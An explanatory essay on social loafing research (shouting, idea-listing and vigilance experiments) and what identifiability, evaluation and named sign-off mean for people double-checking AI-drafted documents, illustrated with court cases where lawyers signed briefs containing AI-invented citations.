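# Identifiability, evaluation and named sign-off as remedies for loafing among reviewers

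## What is loafing among reviewers, and how could naming them stop it?

Social loafing is the tendency of people to put less effort into a task when their output is pooled with others' than when it stands alone. Psychologists named it in the 1970s and at first measured it with simple physical tasks. It matters to any organisation that has two people check the same work, as many now do with text drafted by AI. The second check adds little if each reviewer relies on the other to check carefully. One proposed remedy is to hold each reviewer accountable by name.

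In November 2025, two lawyers filed a motion in a federal court in Pennsylvania that illustrates the problem. Both had signed it, yet it contained at least eight false citations. According to the judge, Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc*, a law clerk at the New York firm leading the defence had done the research with AI tools. The lead lawyer, by her own account, asked the clerk to confirm every citation, accepted the clerk's assurance and signed. Local counsel, who had vouched for her to the court, also signed without reading the cited cases. The reliance ran mostly from local counsel to lead counsel to the clerk, but Kearney was also troubled that the lead lawyer had relied on local counsel, who was relying on her. The judge's own staff found the errors.

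One case cannot show that these lawyers tried less hard because there were two of them. The lead lawyer blamed a deadline of three business days, and nobody knows how carefully either lawyer would have checked the motion if working alone. To measure loafing, a researcher has to watch the same people do the same job alone and with others.

### Shouting alone and in company

In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) used noise to measure how hard people work alone and in groups. They were following up a rope-pulling study by Ringelmann, in which groups of eight had managed only 49% of the sum of their individual pulls. In their first experiment, 48 male students sat in groups of six in a soundproofed room and cheered or clapped as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone or in twos, fours and sixes. The researchers converted sound-level meter readings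 from decibels, which approximate how loud a noise seems, into units of sound pressure, which reflect the work that goes into making it.

A person alone averaged about 3.7 dynes per square centimetre. The average per person fell to 2.6 in pairs, 1.8 in groups of four and about 1.5 in groups of six. Pairs produced 71% of what their members could produce in total alone, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%.

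Those figures overstate the loafing, because people who shout in different directions or peak at different moments produce less combined sound than the sum of their individual shouts, even if everyone shouts as loudly as possible. The second experiment, with 36 male students, therefore measured how loudly a man shouted alone when he believed others were shouting with him. Participants wore blindfolds, and headphones that played a constant recording of six people shouting, so that nobody could hear himself or anyone else. On some trials, the experimenters switched one man's headphones to a separate track and used it to tell him that one other person, or the whole group, would shout with him. The others were told that he would shout alone.

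Only one person was shouting in each of these pseudo-groups, so poor coordination could not reduce the noise. Men who believed they had one partner still shouted at only 82% of their solo level, and men who believed they had five shouted at 74%. Real pairs in the same experiment reached 66%, and real groups of six reached 36%. Latane and colleagues concluded that about half the loss came from loafing and half from poor coordination. That split is rough, since by their figures loafing accounts for 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in pairs and 26 of the 64 lost in groups of six.

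The authors offered three explanations for why people hold back. People may suspect their partners of slacking and ease off to keep things fair. They may aim for a noise that is just loud enough, which takes less effort from each member of a group. Or they may sense that their effort earns them little, since the experimenter hears only the combined noise. In a group of *n*, each person then gets only one *n*th of the credit for his effort, and nobody can single him out for blame.

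Latane and colleagues concluded from the last account that free riding would end if each contribution were identifiable and rewards were tied to it. Naming reviewers helps less if the "loud enough" account is right. A reviewer who thinks a moderately careful look is enough because a colleague is also looking may still think so with their name on the form.

Shouting on request is also very different from checking a document. The closest parallel the authors could cite was a 1977 study by Petty, Harkins, Williams and Latane, in which people evaluating poems and editorials reported less mental effort when they were among other unidentifiable evaluators than when they alone were responsible. Those reports are evidence of how hard people felt they were trying, but they don't show whether their judgments got worse.

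### The same ideas in a review

Experimenters call a condition *collective* when they combine individual outputs into one group product, and *coactive* when people work side by side but their outputs stay separate. Two reviewers who sign a single approval are in a collective condition. If each submits a separate list of errors, the condition is coactive, even if they share an office and read the same document.

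*Identifiability* means being able to tell who produced which output. The Pennsylvania motion had less of it than its two signatures suggest, because they showed who had approved the document but not what either lawyer had checked. *Evaluation potential* means being able to judge a person's output. It requires both identifiability and a *standard of comparison*, which can be a correct answer, a past score or other people's scores. If a reviewer hands in a list of five errors, a manager knows whose list it is, but five is a good result if the document had six errors and a poor one if it had sixty.

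*Accountability* means expecting to have to justify one's decisions to someone, and to face consequences if the justification fails. If a reviewer's score is kept on file but nobody will ever raise it with them, the reviewer is open to evaluation but hardly accountable.

Another difference between reviewing and shouting makes loafing more tempting for reviewers. Each extra voice adds some noise, but a second reviewer adds nothing by catching an error the first has already caught. Psychologists use the word *dispensability* for the feeling that one's effort makes no difference because someone else's will do. A reviewer can feel dispensable even when fully identifiable.

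Reviewers can rely too much on a machine as well as on a colleague. *Automation bias* is using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads to *commission errors*, in which people follow wrong advice or accept wrong output from the aid, as the law clerk did with the false citations. It also leads to *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it. A lawyer makes an omission error if she runs a brief through citation-checking software, gets no warning and so never opens a misquoted case. Automation bias and loafing can look the same from the outside, since in both someone approves work they have not examined. The difference affects the remedy, because a manager who replaces a pair of reviewers with a single reviewer stops that person from relying on a colleague but not from relying on the machine.

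### What a second reviewer is worth

Suppose a document contains 100 errors and a careful reviewer working alone catches 80. If a second, equally careful reviewer also checks it, and their misses are independent, then the errors the first reviewer missed are no likelier than any others to be missed by the second. The second reviewer therefore catches 16 of the remaining 20, and the pair catches 96. In general, if each reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, the pair catches a share of 1 − (1 − *d*)².

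Each reviewer may ease off because the other is there. If each then catches 60 of the 100 errors, the pair catches 84, so the organisation pays for a second reviewer and finds only four more errors than one careful reviewer would have found alone. If each catches about 55, the pair catches 80, the same as one careful reviewer.

In the shouting data, men who believed they had one partner shouted at 82% of their solo volume. If detection fell by the same proportion, each reviewer would catch roughly 66 errors and the pair about 88, though there is no good reason to think that attention follows loudness so closely. On this arithmetic, each reviewer's catch would have to fall by nearly a third before the pair caught no more than one reviewer working alone.

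It is generous, though, to assume that reviewers miss errors independently, especially in AI-drafted text. An invented citation looks like a real one, so two people who only read the page will tend to miss it together. In Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), a set of sworn statements from lawyers in a Kansas patent case, local counsel declared that he had read two briefs in full. He checked none of their quotations or citations, several of which ChatGPT had fabricated, because none drew his attention.

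Much the same happened in an insurance case before the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Lawyers at one firm built a brief on an AI-generated outline from another firm, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. The special master, a retired magistrate judge appointed to handle a dispute over documents, admitted that some of the authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him too, until he looked them up and found that they did not exist.

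Such shared blind spots lower every figure above. The last column of the table assumes that 10 of the 100 errors are invisible to both reviewers and that their misses on the other 90 are independent.

| Errors each reviewer catches, out of 100 | Pair's catch if all misses are independent | Pair's catch if neither can see 10 of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 96 | 89 |
| 60 | 84 | 80 |
| 55 | 80 | 76 |

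With those 10 errors out of reach, two reviewers who catch 60 each are already no better than one careful person.

These sums include only the errors caught. They don't measure effort, which can rise without more errors being caught, as when a reviewer rereads a page whose mistakes can be found only by checking the sources. They also leave out the wrongful rejection of sound work, which becomes more common with a second reviewer. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 of every 100 sound items, independently of the other, and one objection is enough to send an item back, the pair sends back nearly 10. Reviewers who fear blame for a missed error can protect themselves by objecting more often. They will then catch more errors and reject more sound work, perhaps without reading any more closely.

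### A name, a promise and a standard

Workplaces have three common ways of making a reviewer answerable. The first is the *audit log*, an automatic record of who did what in a system and when. Local counsel in the Pennsylvania case filed the motion with his own electronic credentials, so there was no doubt about who had submitted it. But a supervisor can't tell from a login and a filing time whether the person opened any of the cited cases.

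A *sign-off*, or attestation, is a named person's recorded statement that he or she has checked a piece of work and approves it. It adds a promise to the name. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the rules of civil procedure gives that promise unusual force. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Judge Kearney stressed that the signer cannot delegate this duty to a subordinate or a colleague. He ordered the lead lawyer to pay $4,000 from her own pocket, and required both lawyers to send his opinion to professional organisations as a lesson to others. A sign-off backed by sanctions comes close to full accountability, unlike an initialled box on an internal form that nobody will ever ask about.

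*Accuracy feedback* tells reviewers how many errors they caught, missed or wrongly reported. This gives them a standard for judging their work, which a log or a signature does not. It is harder to provide because someone has to know the right answers. One method is to place *seeded errors*, known mistakes, among the items under review and count how many each reviewer finds. To measure false alarms, someone must also track the sound items that each reviewer rejects.

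In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), five lawyers gave their names and promises by signing two briefs, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that none of them had verified the case law. Two had not read the briefs. A co-counsel with thirty years' experience had inserted citations from ChatGPT. He swore that he had meant to check them but did not, at a time when his mother and aunt were dying. A junior associate had added exhibit numbers and suggested corrections to typing errors in one brief, but nobody expected him to second-guess the co-counsel. Local counsel relied on both of them.

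Courts hear about the signatures that failed, but nobody counts the times a lawyer who was about to sign decided to look up the cases first. The Kansas briefs therefore prove only that a name and an enforceable promise can be present without a check. Local counsel later told the court that he now checks every citation himself or runs the document through a commercial citation checker. It is hard to tell what moved him, because he was asking the court not to sanction him, a newspaper had already printed his name, and he had signed his name before, too. It is still unclear whether a name is enough on its own, or whether people check more carefully only when someone else can tell how well they did it.

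## Did people stop loafing once their own output could be identified?

In the 1979 shouting experiments, the men could expect the sound meter to register their own noise when they shouted alone, but only the combined noise when they shouted in a group or thought they did. They shouted less in a group, but they were also always anonymous there. Latane and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the men eased off because other people were shouting too or because nobody would know how loud each man had been. Measuring each person separately would end the loafing only if anonymity was the cause.

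### A microphone for each person

The same three researchers, Williams, Harkins and Latane (1981), separated the two causes in a pair of cheering experiments, published in *Identifiability as a Deterrent to Social Loafing*. Shepperd (1993) describes the first experiment in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, a review of research on why people hold back in groups. Participants sat in a soundproof room wearing blindfolds and headsets. The study was about effort, but the researchers told them it was about how sensory feedback affects the sounds people make.

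In the first part, participants believed they were shouting alone on some trials and with one or five other people on the rest, but everyone shouted alone every time. They shouted less when they thought others were joining in, as the men had in 1979.

In the second part, the researchers gave each person an individual microphone and explained that they could now tell how loudly that person shouted on every trial. Participants again believed that they were shouting alone, with one other person or with five others, but this time they shouted equally loudly in all three situations. Believing that others were shouting with them therefore can't by itself explain why they had held back before.

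Shepperd concludes that people try harder when they believe their contributions are identifiable, whether they work alone or with others. That is probably right, but it doesn't follow from the equal shouting alone. Shepperd gives no sound levels, and people can be equally loud by shouting at full strength every time or by shouting feebly every time. The order of the two parts is also a problem, because everyone had already done a round of shouting before the microphones were introduced, and hoarse people may be less able to vary their loudness.

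### Two ways to close the gap

Williams and colleagues dealt with this in their second experiment by comparing three conditions. In one, participants believed the researchers could identify their shouts only when they shouted alone, as in the earlier studies. In another, they believed their shouts were always identifiable. In the last, they believed nobody could ever identify their shouts, even when they shouted alone.

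| When people thought their shouts were identifiable | Did they shout less in company? | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Only when alone | Yes | High alone, lower in company |
| Always | No | High throughout |
| Never | No | Low throughout |

There was no loafing in the last condition, total anonymity, because loafing is defined as the gap between people's output alone and in a group, and that gap had closed. But it had closed because people shouting alone had dropped to the group level, so an experimenter who looked only at the gap would have wrongly judged total anonymity a complete success.

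Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues (1985), in *Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, repeated the shouting experiment with pairs of students, only one of whom shouted on each trial. Students who thought they were shouting alone averaged 9.30 dynes per square centimetre, the unit of sound pressure used in 1979. Those who thought their partner was shouting too averaged 7.89, about 15% less.

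Barefoot and colleagues did not vary identifiability, but their figures illustrate two ways a remedy could close the gap between solo and shared shouts. It might raise shared shouts from 7.89 to 9.30, or lower solo shouts from 9.30 to 7.89.

The same students also clapped, and Barefoot and colleagues found no gap between clapping alone (an average of 3.94) and together (3.92). They suspected that clapping depends more on physical strength than shouting does, since men clapped significantly louder than women but did not shout significantly louder. Everyone may have clapped as hard as they could on every trial, or half-heartedly on every trial. The two averages are consistent with both explanations, and telling them apart would require a further condition, such as a reward for loud clapping.

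A manager can make the same mistake by comparing only reviewers who work alone with reviewers who work in pairs. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 errors in every 100 either way. The manager would find no loafing and might decide not to record who checked what. But if nobody in that office has ever traced a missed error back to a reviewer, the staff may be like the people whose shouts were never identifiable. They might all catch 80 if someone could tell their work apart. To find out, the manager has to compare their catch with the number of errors actually present, or with what similar reviewers catch when their work is identifiable.

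People in the always-identifiable condition shouted as hard in company as they did alone, but they may not have shouted as hard as they could. Shepperd doubts that participants in most loafing experiments accept the instruction to do their utmost, and thinks they more likely aim to do well enough to satisfy the experimenter. If so, identifying people raises their effort on shared work to the level they would put in alone while someone was measuring them, and nobody has shown that it raises their effort any further. That level may be a poor standard for reviewing AI-drafted text, if people working alone also tend to trust what they read.

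Anonymity does not always reduce effort, either. Shepperd describes a 1981 study in which Williams measured the typing speed of students at a secretarial school. Students whose speed would be pooled with that of randomly chosen classmates typed more slowly than students whose speed would be judged individually. Students pooled with three friends of their own choosing tended to type faster than those judged individually.

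In a 1989 experiment by Shepperd and Wright, people thought of uses for an object, either alone or as anonymous members of a group. The anonymous members produced fewer uses, except when doing well would spare their group a tedious memory task. Then they worked as hard as people on their own. Anonymous people can evidently work hard when they care about their group or want what it could gain. Identifiability, which closed the gap in the cheering experiments, is one of several remedies.

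### Why people ease off when nobody can pick them out

Latane and colleagues had suggested that people ease off in a group because they can "hide in the crowd", where they escape blame and earn little credit. The microphones made each person's shouting identifiable, so they could no longer hide. *Ringelmann Revisited* (Kerr and Bruun, 1981) examined alternative explanations for loafing, with people pumping air instead of shouting. Shepperd cites it alongside Williams and colleagues in support of the hiding explanation.

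The 1979 results also fit the idea that people were saving their strength. Each man shouted both alone and in company, and shouting is tiring. A man who wanted to do well might have held back on the shared trials so that he could do his best on the solo ones, where his own effort would show. He isn't lazy on this account, and his total effort may be as high as anyone's.

The never-identifiable condition is evidence that people weren't only saving their strength for the trials that counted. People in that condition had no reason to save strength for any particular trial, because no shout would ever be credited to them. If they had been rationing a fixed supply of effort, they could have spread it evenly and been moderately loud throughout. Williams and colleagues instead reported consistently low effort, which suggests that people took it easy because nobody could hold them accountable. The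 evidence is weaker if their effort was only somewhat low, because moderate effort on every trial would also fall short of the loudest solo shouts.

Even so, people sometimes move their effort to the work that is their own. In another of their experiments, Barefoot and colleagues played students rapid series of six to twelve tones through headphones, in the left ear, the right ear or both at once, and had them count the tones. When students did only one kind of counting at a time, they showed the opposite of loafing, making slightly more errors alone (an average miscount of 0.43 tones) than with a partner (0.32). When they had to count some tones individually and others jointly with the partner at the same time, they made more errors on the shared tones. Barefoot and colleagues suggested that a person with limited attention gives it to the individual task first.

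Many reviewers do work under their own names and also check other people's. A lawyer or an engineer, for example, may be the second reader of a colleague's draft. If her employer tracks only her own work, she has good reason to give the draft whatever attention is left over. Putting her name on the second check as well would remove that reason, but it would not give her more time. She might check the draft more carefully by taking less care over her own work, and an employer who measured only the second check would miss the loss.

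Other people hold back because they don't want to be taken advantage of. Shepperd describes a 1983 experiment in which Kerr had people pump air to reach a set target, either alone or with a capable partner. People whose partner worked hard pumped less than those working alone, apparently because they could leave the job to the partner. People whose partner seemed to be making little effort also pumped less. Kerr called this second result the sucker effect, in which people would rather do worse at the task than make up for a partner who could do his share.

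Kerr also checked whether people were just copying a lazy example. He had some participants work individually beside a capable person who was visibly making little effort, and they pumped as hard as participants who were alone. People reduced their effort in response to a slacker only when the two shared a result.

Giving each person a microphone may not cure this, because the participants were reacting to what they believed about their partner. It could even make things worse. Suppose two reviewers share responsibility for approving documents and can both see the log. If one notices the other approves every document within a minute, he may decide he has been doing the work for both of them and start to hurry too. This is a guess, since Kerr's experiment used pumps rather than documents, but it gives managers a reason to consider who sees the record as well as whose name is on it.

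### What a shout leaves out

In a shouting experiment, effort and performance are almost the same thing, because a person who tries harder makes more noise, and more noise is always better. Williams and colleagues therefore didn't need to ask whether people who tried harder also did better work. That is a separate question for reviewers, who have to judge whether an odd sentence is wrong or merely clumsy and can err in either direction. Shouting requires no such judgement, so these experiments can't show whether people who know they are identifiable reject more correct work.

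The evidence for loafing is also weaker when people have to make decisions. Barefoot and colleagues ran seven experiments, two of them on decision-making, and neither of the two produced a clear loafing effect. In the tasks where quality mattered and people did loaf, both the quality and the quantity of their work suffered. Finding no gap is no more informative for decisions than it was for clapping, so these results don't show that people deciding things together always try hard. We also can't assume that a drop in loudness carries over to judgement, or that a microphone would restore whatever had been lost.

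Errors may also be rare. In the shouting experiments, everyone made a sound on every trial, so the microphones picked up a weak effort straight away. But a reviewer who reads a clean document carefully and finds nothing hands in the same empty form as one who never opened it. Suppose that 4 out of 200 documents contain a serious error. A reviewer who approves all 200 unread will be right about 196 of them, or 98%. A careful colleague who finds three of the four errors and never objects wrongly will be right about 199. Although their names are on every form, their records differ on only three documents, and nobody will see that difference until someone discovers the errors by other means.

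Each shout in the 1979 experiments lasted five seconds, and a person can decide to make an effort for that long. Someone reading a long contract may have made the same decision at nine in the morning and still drift off from boredom by eleven, without choosing to slack. The prospect of being identified can change what people choose to do, but it may do less for attention that slips without their noticing. Shepperd lists experiments from 1982 onwards in which people loafed at a duller task, visual vigilance, which means watching for occasional signals. That is much closer than shouting to the work of a reviewer who reads page after page of mostly correct text.

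## Is it enough to be identifiable, or must someone be able to judge the output?

The microphones in the 1981 cheering experiments let the researchers measure how loudly each person shouted and, because everyone was doing the same thing, compare one person's noise with another's. Participants may have stopped loafing because someone knew which noise was theirs, or because someone could tell whether it was a good effort. Workplaces often identify who did the work without providing a way to judge it, as when a log of approvals records who passed each document but not whether the document deserved to pass.

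### Lists that nobody could compare

Harkins and Jackson (1985) separated identifiability from evaluation in *The Role of Evaluation in Eliminating Social Loafing*. People in groups of four listed as many uses as they could for an object. Some believed the experimenter would know which list was theirs, and others believed all the lists would be pooled. The researchers also varied whether participants thought everyone in their group had the same object or each person had a different one. Different objects make the lists hard to compare, because twenty uses for one object may take less effort than twelve for another.

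| | Others have the same object | Others have different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Each list identifiable | More uses | Fewer uses |
| Lists pooled | Fewer uses | Fewer uses |

Identifiability raised output only when comparison was possible. As the last section showed, equal output from identifiable and unidentifiable people can mean that everyone is working hard or that nobody is. *The moderating effects of evaluation apprehension and group goals on social loafing* (Rauzi, 1988), a master's thesis that reviews the early experiments, describes people whose output could not be compared as loafing even when it was identifiable.

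A list of three uses looks short whatever the object, so participants could presumably tell that a very poor list would look bad. That rough standard evidently did not make them do much more. Many managers have no better standard when they glance at a colleague's review and think it looks thin.

Offices usually give each reviewer different documents. This saves time, but it puts the reviewers in the right-hand column of the table. If one reviewer reports two errors in a lease and another reports nine in a patent brief, the manager knows who wrote each report but can't tell who read more carefully.

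Rauzi ran a similar experiment with 80 students, who listed uses for common objects in groups of four. He varied whether anyone could evaluate the students individually and whether each group had a goal to reach. Groups with either one produced more than groups with neither. Rauzi questioned both whether his students had been loafing and whether they had worried about evaluation, so his experiment adds only a little support.

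### Working beside someone

The loafing experiments, which found that working in a group made people try less hard, seemed to conflict with older research on *social facilitation*, the tendency of people to perform better when others are present.

Harkins (1987), in *Social Loafing and Social Facilitation*, noticed that facilitation and loafing researchers were making different comparisons. Facilitation researchers compared people working alone with people working side by side, and could score everyone separately. Loafing researchers compared people whose work they could score individually with people whose work they pooled, so joining a group usually also meant escaping evaluation.

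He therefore ran two experiments in which people worked alone or in pairs, and their output either could or could not be evaluated. Earlier research had covered three of these four combinations, but not people working alone whose output could not be evaluated. Without that condition, researchers could not separate the effect of working with others from the effect of evaluation.

According to Rauzi's summary, when the number of workers was the same, people whose output could be evaluated did more than people whose output could not. Pairs also outperformed people working alone. In these experiments, people slacked when nobody could judge their work. Working with others did not cause the slacking and, if anything, improved performance.

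Other researchers found that the presence of others had less uniform effects. In *Social loafing and social facilitation* (1989), an article with the same main title, 64 students solved computerised mazes, either alone or near an experimenters' assistant who was playing on a separate computer. The experimenters also varied whether they could identify the students' scores. Performance depended on how complex the task was and on whether anyone else was present.

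Harkins's result is a reason not to blame a lax review on having a second reviewer. A manager who responds to loafing by cutting the pair to one person removes the stimulation of working beside a colleague, and may still have no way to judge the remaining reviewer's work. But a colleague in the same room is not much like a second name in an approval system, and two reviewers who never meet may be tempted to rely on each other without getting any of that stimulation.

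### Who has to be able to judge?

Participants might also judge their own work, but Seitchik and Harkins (2014), in *The Effects of Nonconscious and Conscious Goals on Performance*, explain that they usually can't because they lack a standard of comparison. A participant may know that she wrote down nineteen uses, but not whether nineteen is good. An experimenter who pools everyone's work may have that standard but cannot see what each person did.

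In *Social Loafing and Self-Evaluation With a Social Standard*, Szymanski and Harkins (1987) promised some participants that they would learn afterwards how many uses for an object earlier participants had produced. This let them judge their own performance, and they did better than people whom nobody could evaluate, even when the experimenter would never see how many uses each of them had produced. In *The Contribution of the Potential for Evaluation to Coaction Effects*, Szymanski, Garczynski and Harkins (2000) report that self-evaluation and evaluation by the experimenter each raised performance, but combining them raised it no further than either one alone.

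Participants in these experiments try harder when they will find out their own scores, even if nobody else will and so nobody can blame or credit them. This counts against the idea that people ease off because they can escape blame and will earn no credit. Some of the participants' effort seems to come from wanting to know how well they can do.

The next experiment was closer to reviewing. In *Social Loafing and Self-Evaluation With an Objective Standard*, Harkins and Szymanski (1988) had people watch for signals and led some of them to expect that they could compare their count with the actual number. This expectation was also enough to eliminate loafing. The equivalent for a reviewer would be to learn, after handing in her list, how many errors the document had contained.

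The total number of errors would be a poor standard for a reviewer to judge herself by. Suppose a document has six errors and she reports six passages. Her total matches, but if only four of those passages contain real errors, she has missed two errors and objected to two sound passages. To judge herself properly, she needs to know which passages were wrong.

The most detailed figures come from a 2000 experiment by Harkins, White and Utman, which Seitchik and Harkins summarise. Participants had ten minutes to list uses for a knife. The experimenters asked one group to do their best. They told two other groups that people could produce 40 uses, urging one to reach that number and mentioning it to the other only as something they might find interesting. Half of each group believed the experimenter would evaluate their output, and half believed he would not.

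| Average number of uses | Do your best | Told of 40 and urged to reach it | Told of 40 as information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter can evaluate | 31.32 | 39.32 | 32.90 |
| Experimenter cannot evaluate | 19.26 | 32.05 | 30.21 |

With no number to aim at, people produced nearly 40% fewer uses when the experimenter could not evaluate them than when he could. Mentioning the number closed almost all of that gap, raising output among people whom nobody else would evaluate from 19.26 uses to 30.21. That was about as many as people produced when they were doing their best for an experimenter who could evaluate them.

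Only people who were urged to reach 40 uses and knew the experimenter could evaluate them came close. The others came from the same pool of students, so they could evidently have done more. Harkins and his co-authors argued that around 30 uses was enough to satisfy people's curiosity about themselves. On this view, the prospect of judging themselves can stop people from loafing without getting them to do as much as they can.

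The bottom row of the table could have another explanation. People who hear that 40 uses are possible learn that there are more to find, and may keep looking for that reason alone, without comparing themselves with anyone. The 1987 experiment is less open to this objection, because the number came afterwards, too late to tell people how far to go. *The effects of evaluative context on performance*, a study of peer groups and goal setting, gives the objection some support. Its results fitted the theory that people work harder to protect their standing when peers can evaluate them, but suggested that self-evaluation may not contribute to the gains from setting goals.

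A target could also backfire in a review. Someone listing uses for a knife can add a few silly ones to reach 40 without doing any harm. But a reviewer who hears that documents like this one usually contain six errors may stop reading after finding the sixth, or, after finding only four, may start objecting to sentences that are ugly but correct.

A group can also judge itself. In two experiments published in 1989, Harkins and Szymanski showed that people stopped loafing when they had a standard for judging the whole group's performance. The first used a *maximising* task, where more is better, and the second used an *optimising* task, where accuracy or quality counts. Reviewing is mostly an optimising task, so the second experiment is more relevant to reviewers.

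That result weakens the case for putting a name on every check, because telling people how well they had done as a group was enough to end the loafing without judging each member separately. Two reviewers who sign a single approval might therefore check more carefully if they could learn how many errors they had caught together compared with other pairs. Members could still have loafed and shared in a good group result. People in these experiments apparently did not, but colleagues who already resent each other might.

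Szymanski and colleagues also studied the *coactor*, the person working alongside. In their first experiment, people did better when the coactor could evaluate them than when nobody could, and being able to evaluate themselves too did not improve their performance further. In the second, people did better when both the coactor and the experimenter could evaluate them than when only one of the two could.

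If reviewers behave the same way, showing their results to both a manager and a colleague should increase their effort more than showing them to only one. If a reviewer's manager already sees her results, sending them to her as well should not change how hard she tries, though it may teach her what she tends to miss. The pump experiments in the last section give some reason for caution about showing results to a colleague, since people eased off when they could see that a capable partner was slacking.

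### Judging jobs instead of listing uses

Elizabeth Weldon and Gina Gargano had people read and rate descriptions, a task closer to reviewing a document than listing uses for a knife is. Their first paper on the subject, *Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985), reports two experiments. In the first, 23 men rated a series of job descriptions, believing the study was about the work that college students prefer. Some believed they shared responsibility for the task, and others believed they alone were responsible. As the researchers had predicted, those who believed they shared it put in less mental effort.

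Effort of this kind can't be observed directly, so Weldon and Gargano inferred it from mathematical models of how each man reached his ratings. Suppose each description gives the pay, hours, location and chance of promotion. A researcher can look for the formula that best predicts one person's ratings from those four facts. If pay alone predicts them almost perfectly, the person probably ignored the rest, whereas if all four facts carry weight, he probably read more of the description. The method can catch people who take shortcuts even though a hasty rating looks the same on the form as a careful one.

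In *Cognitive Loafing*, Weldon and Gargano (1988) found that people who shared responsibility for judgements put more thought into them if they were accountable for them. So the remedy that worked for shouting and for lists also seems to work for judgement, at least as measured by how much thought people gave it.

The job ratings can't show whether accountability improved the students' judgements, because a student's opinion of a job has no right answer. Someone who cares only about pay can rate jobs by pay alone and be correct about his own preferences. Reviewers take a similar shortcut when they check a draft's layout and tone but never open its sources, and that shortcut does let errors through. The ratings suggest that accountability would make such a reviewer look at more of the document, but they don't show that he would find more of its errors or leave the sound parts alone.

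### Seventy-eight studies together

In *Social Loafing*, Karau and Williams (1993) combined 78 studies of physical, perceptual and mental tasks. To put these tasks on one scale, they divided each gap between coactive and collective performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The average gap was 0.44 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 67 in 100 people working coactively outdo the average person working collectively, compared with 50 in 100 if there were no loafing.

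The size of the gap depended heavily on when people's output could be evaluated.

| When output could be evaluated | Average gap, in standard deviations | People in 100 working coactively who outdo the average collective worker |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the coactive condition | 0.59 | 72 |
| In both conditions | 0.08 | 53 |
| In neither condition | −0.12 | 45 |

Loafing nearly vanished when people were open to evaluation in both conditions. The minus sign in the last row means that people did slightly more in the collective condition. That figure comes from so few comparisons that it could easily be chance, and it is not good evidence that unjudged people work harder in groups.

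The last row also doesn't show that evaluation is unnecessary, because it measures the gap between two conditions rather than how hard anyone worked, and people may have done little in both. The comparison between the first two rows has a different weakness, since studies that allowed evaluation in both conditions may also have used different tasks or participants from the rest. Harkins and Jackson avoided that problem by varying whether participants' outputs could be compared within a single experiment, and their result was in the same direction.

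Shepperd notes that the losses in this research are mainly differences between people who pool their efforts and people whose efforts are considered individually, not necessarily changes in one group over time. A manager who starts evaluating a team therefore can't assume an improvement of 0.59. Reviewers who have gone unjudged for five years may have formed habits that a student in a one-hour experiment had no time to form.

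The averages may also hide differences between people. Charbonnier (1998) considered it beyond doubt that people loaf when nobody can evaluate their collective work, but thought it unclear whether some are more sensitive to this than others. The study of peer groups and goals proposed that evaluation has more effect on people who are quick to feel a threat to their self-esteem. If so, the same scoring system might change one reviewer's work a lot and barely affect another's.

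### A logged name and an undiscovered miss

These experiments imply that people loaf less when at least one judge knows what they produced and has a standard to compare it with. The judge may be a manager, a colleague, the group or the worker herself, but the same judge must have both pieces of information. In a pooled experiment, the participant knows her output and the experimenter may know what a good score is, but nobody can evaluate her because neither of them knows both.

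Suppose a reviewer checks thirty AI-drafted contract summaries a week. The system logs her name and the time of each approval, and nobody rereads a summary after she has passed it. One week she flags four. Her manager can see that number, but neither of them knows whether four summaries were bad or fourteen. Her colleagues can't tell from their own results, because they all had different contracts.

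The log meets the first part of the rule by identifying the reviewer, but it doesn't meet the second because no one can use it to judge her review. Going by Harkins and Jackson, she has little more reason to read closely than if the log had no names. A second signature or a more precise timestamp would not help, because neither would show what she missed.

In some jobs, no one can check an approval against the facts until later, when a customer complains about a wrong renewal date or a judge looks up a citation. A reviewer who expects such a check may be careful from the start. Her expectation matters because participants in the experiments responded to what they believed about evaluation. If she has worked there for years and has never heard about an error she missed, she has probably stopped expecting a check.

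She may also be careful because she takes pride in her work or worries about the people who rely on the contracts. The experiments don't rule this out. They lasted only minutes, and the students were listing uses for a knife, a task where poor work harmed nobody.

A manager who doesn't know the right answers can still create a standard by having two reviewers check the same document and list its errors separately, so that their work can be compared. Suppose one reviewer finds 8 errors, the other finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 4 of the second's 6, so she probably catches about two-thirds of all the errors. If so, her 8 errors imply a total of about 12. The two lists together contain 10 different errors, which leaves about 2 that neither reviewer found.

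The estimate is too low if the reviewers share blind spots, because errors in those blind spots appear on neither list. Someone also has to check that each reported error is real. Otherwise a reviewer can look thorough, and make her colleague look careless, by padding her list with false objections.

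## When does identifying people fail to improve their work?

A reviewer who is named and scored may still see little point in reading closely, because a colleague will probably catch whatever she misses. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, found that people put in less effort for this reason even when everyone can see what they did.

In the first of three experiments, 189 students of high or low ability worked in groups of two, four or eight. The researchers varied how individual scores combined into a group score. The group gets its best member's score in a *disjunctive* task and its worst member's score in a *conjunctive* task. Shepperd describes how this worked in pairs of students who blew air, each believing they were better or worse at it than their partner. Those who thought they were better tried harder when the best score counted,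 and those who thought they were worse tried harder when the worst score counted. Both tried less hard when their partner's score would determine the result.

Group size made no difference in that experiment, which Kerr and Bruun attributed to a flaw in their procedure. They corrected it in a second experiment with 73 students, and effort fell as groups grew, in both kinds of task. The students were fully identifiable at every group size, so anonymity didn't cause the drop in effort. Kerr and Bruun called this *free riding* to distinguish it from social loafing.

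### One catch is enough

Double checking is disjunctive for any single error, because only one reviewer needs to catch it. It is less disjunctive for a whole document, because the weaker reviewer may find errors that the stronger one missed. She is therefore more useful than the weaker partner in the air-blowing task, whose score added nothing when the best score counted. But she may not feel useful if she is checking a senior colleague's work, as the junior associate was in the Kansas case.

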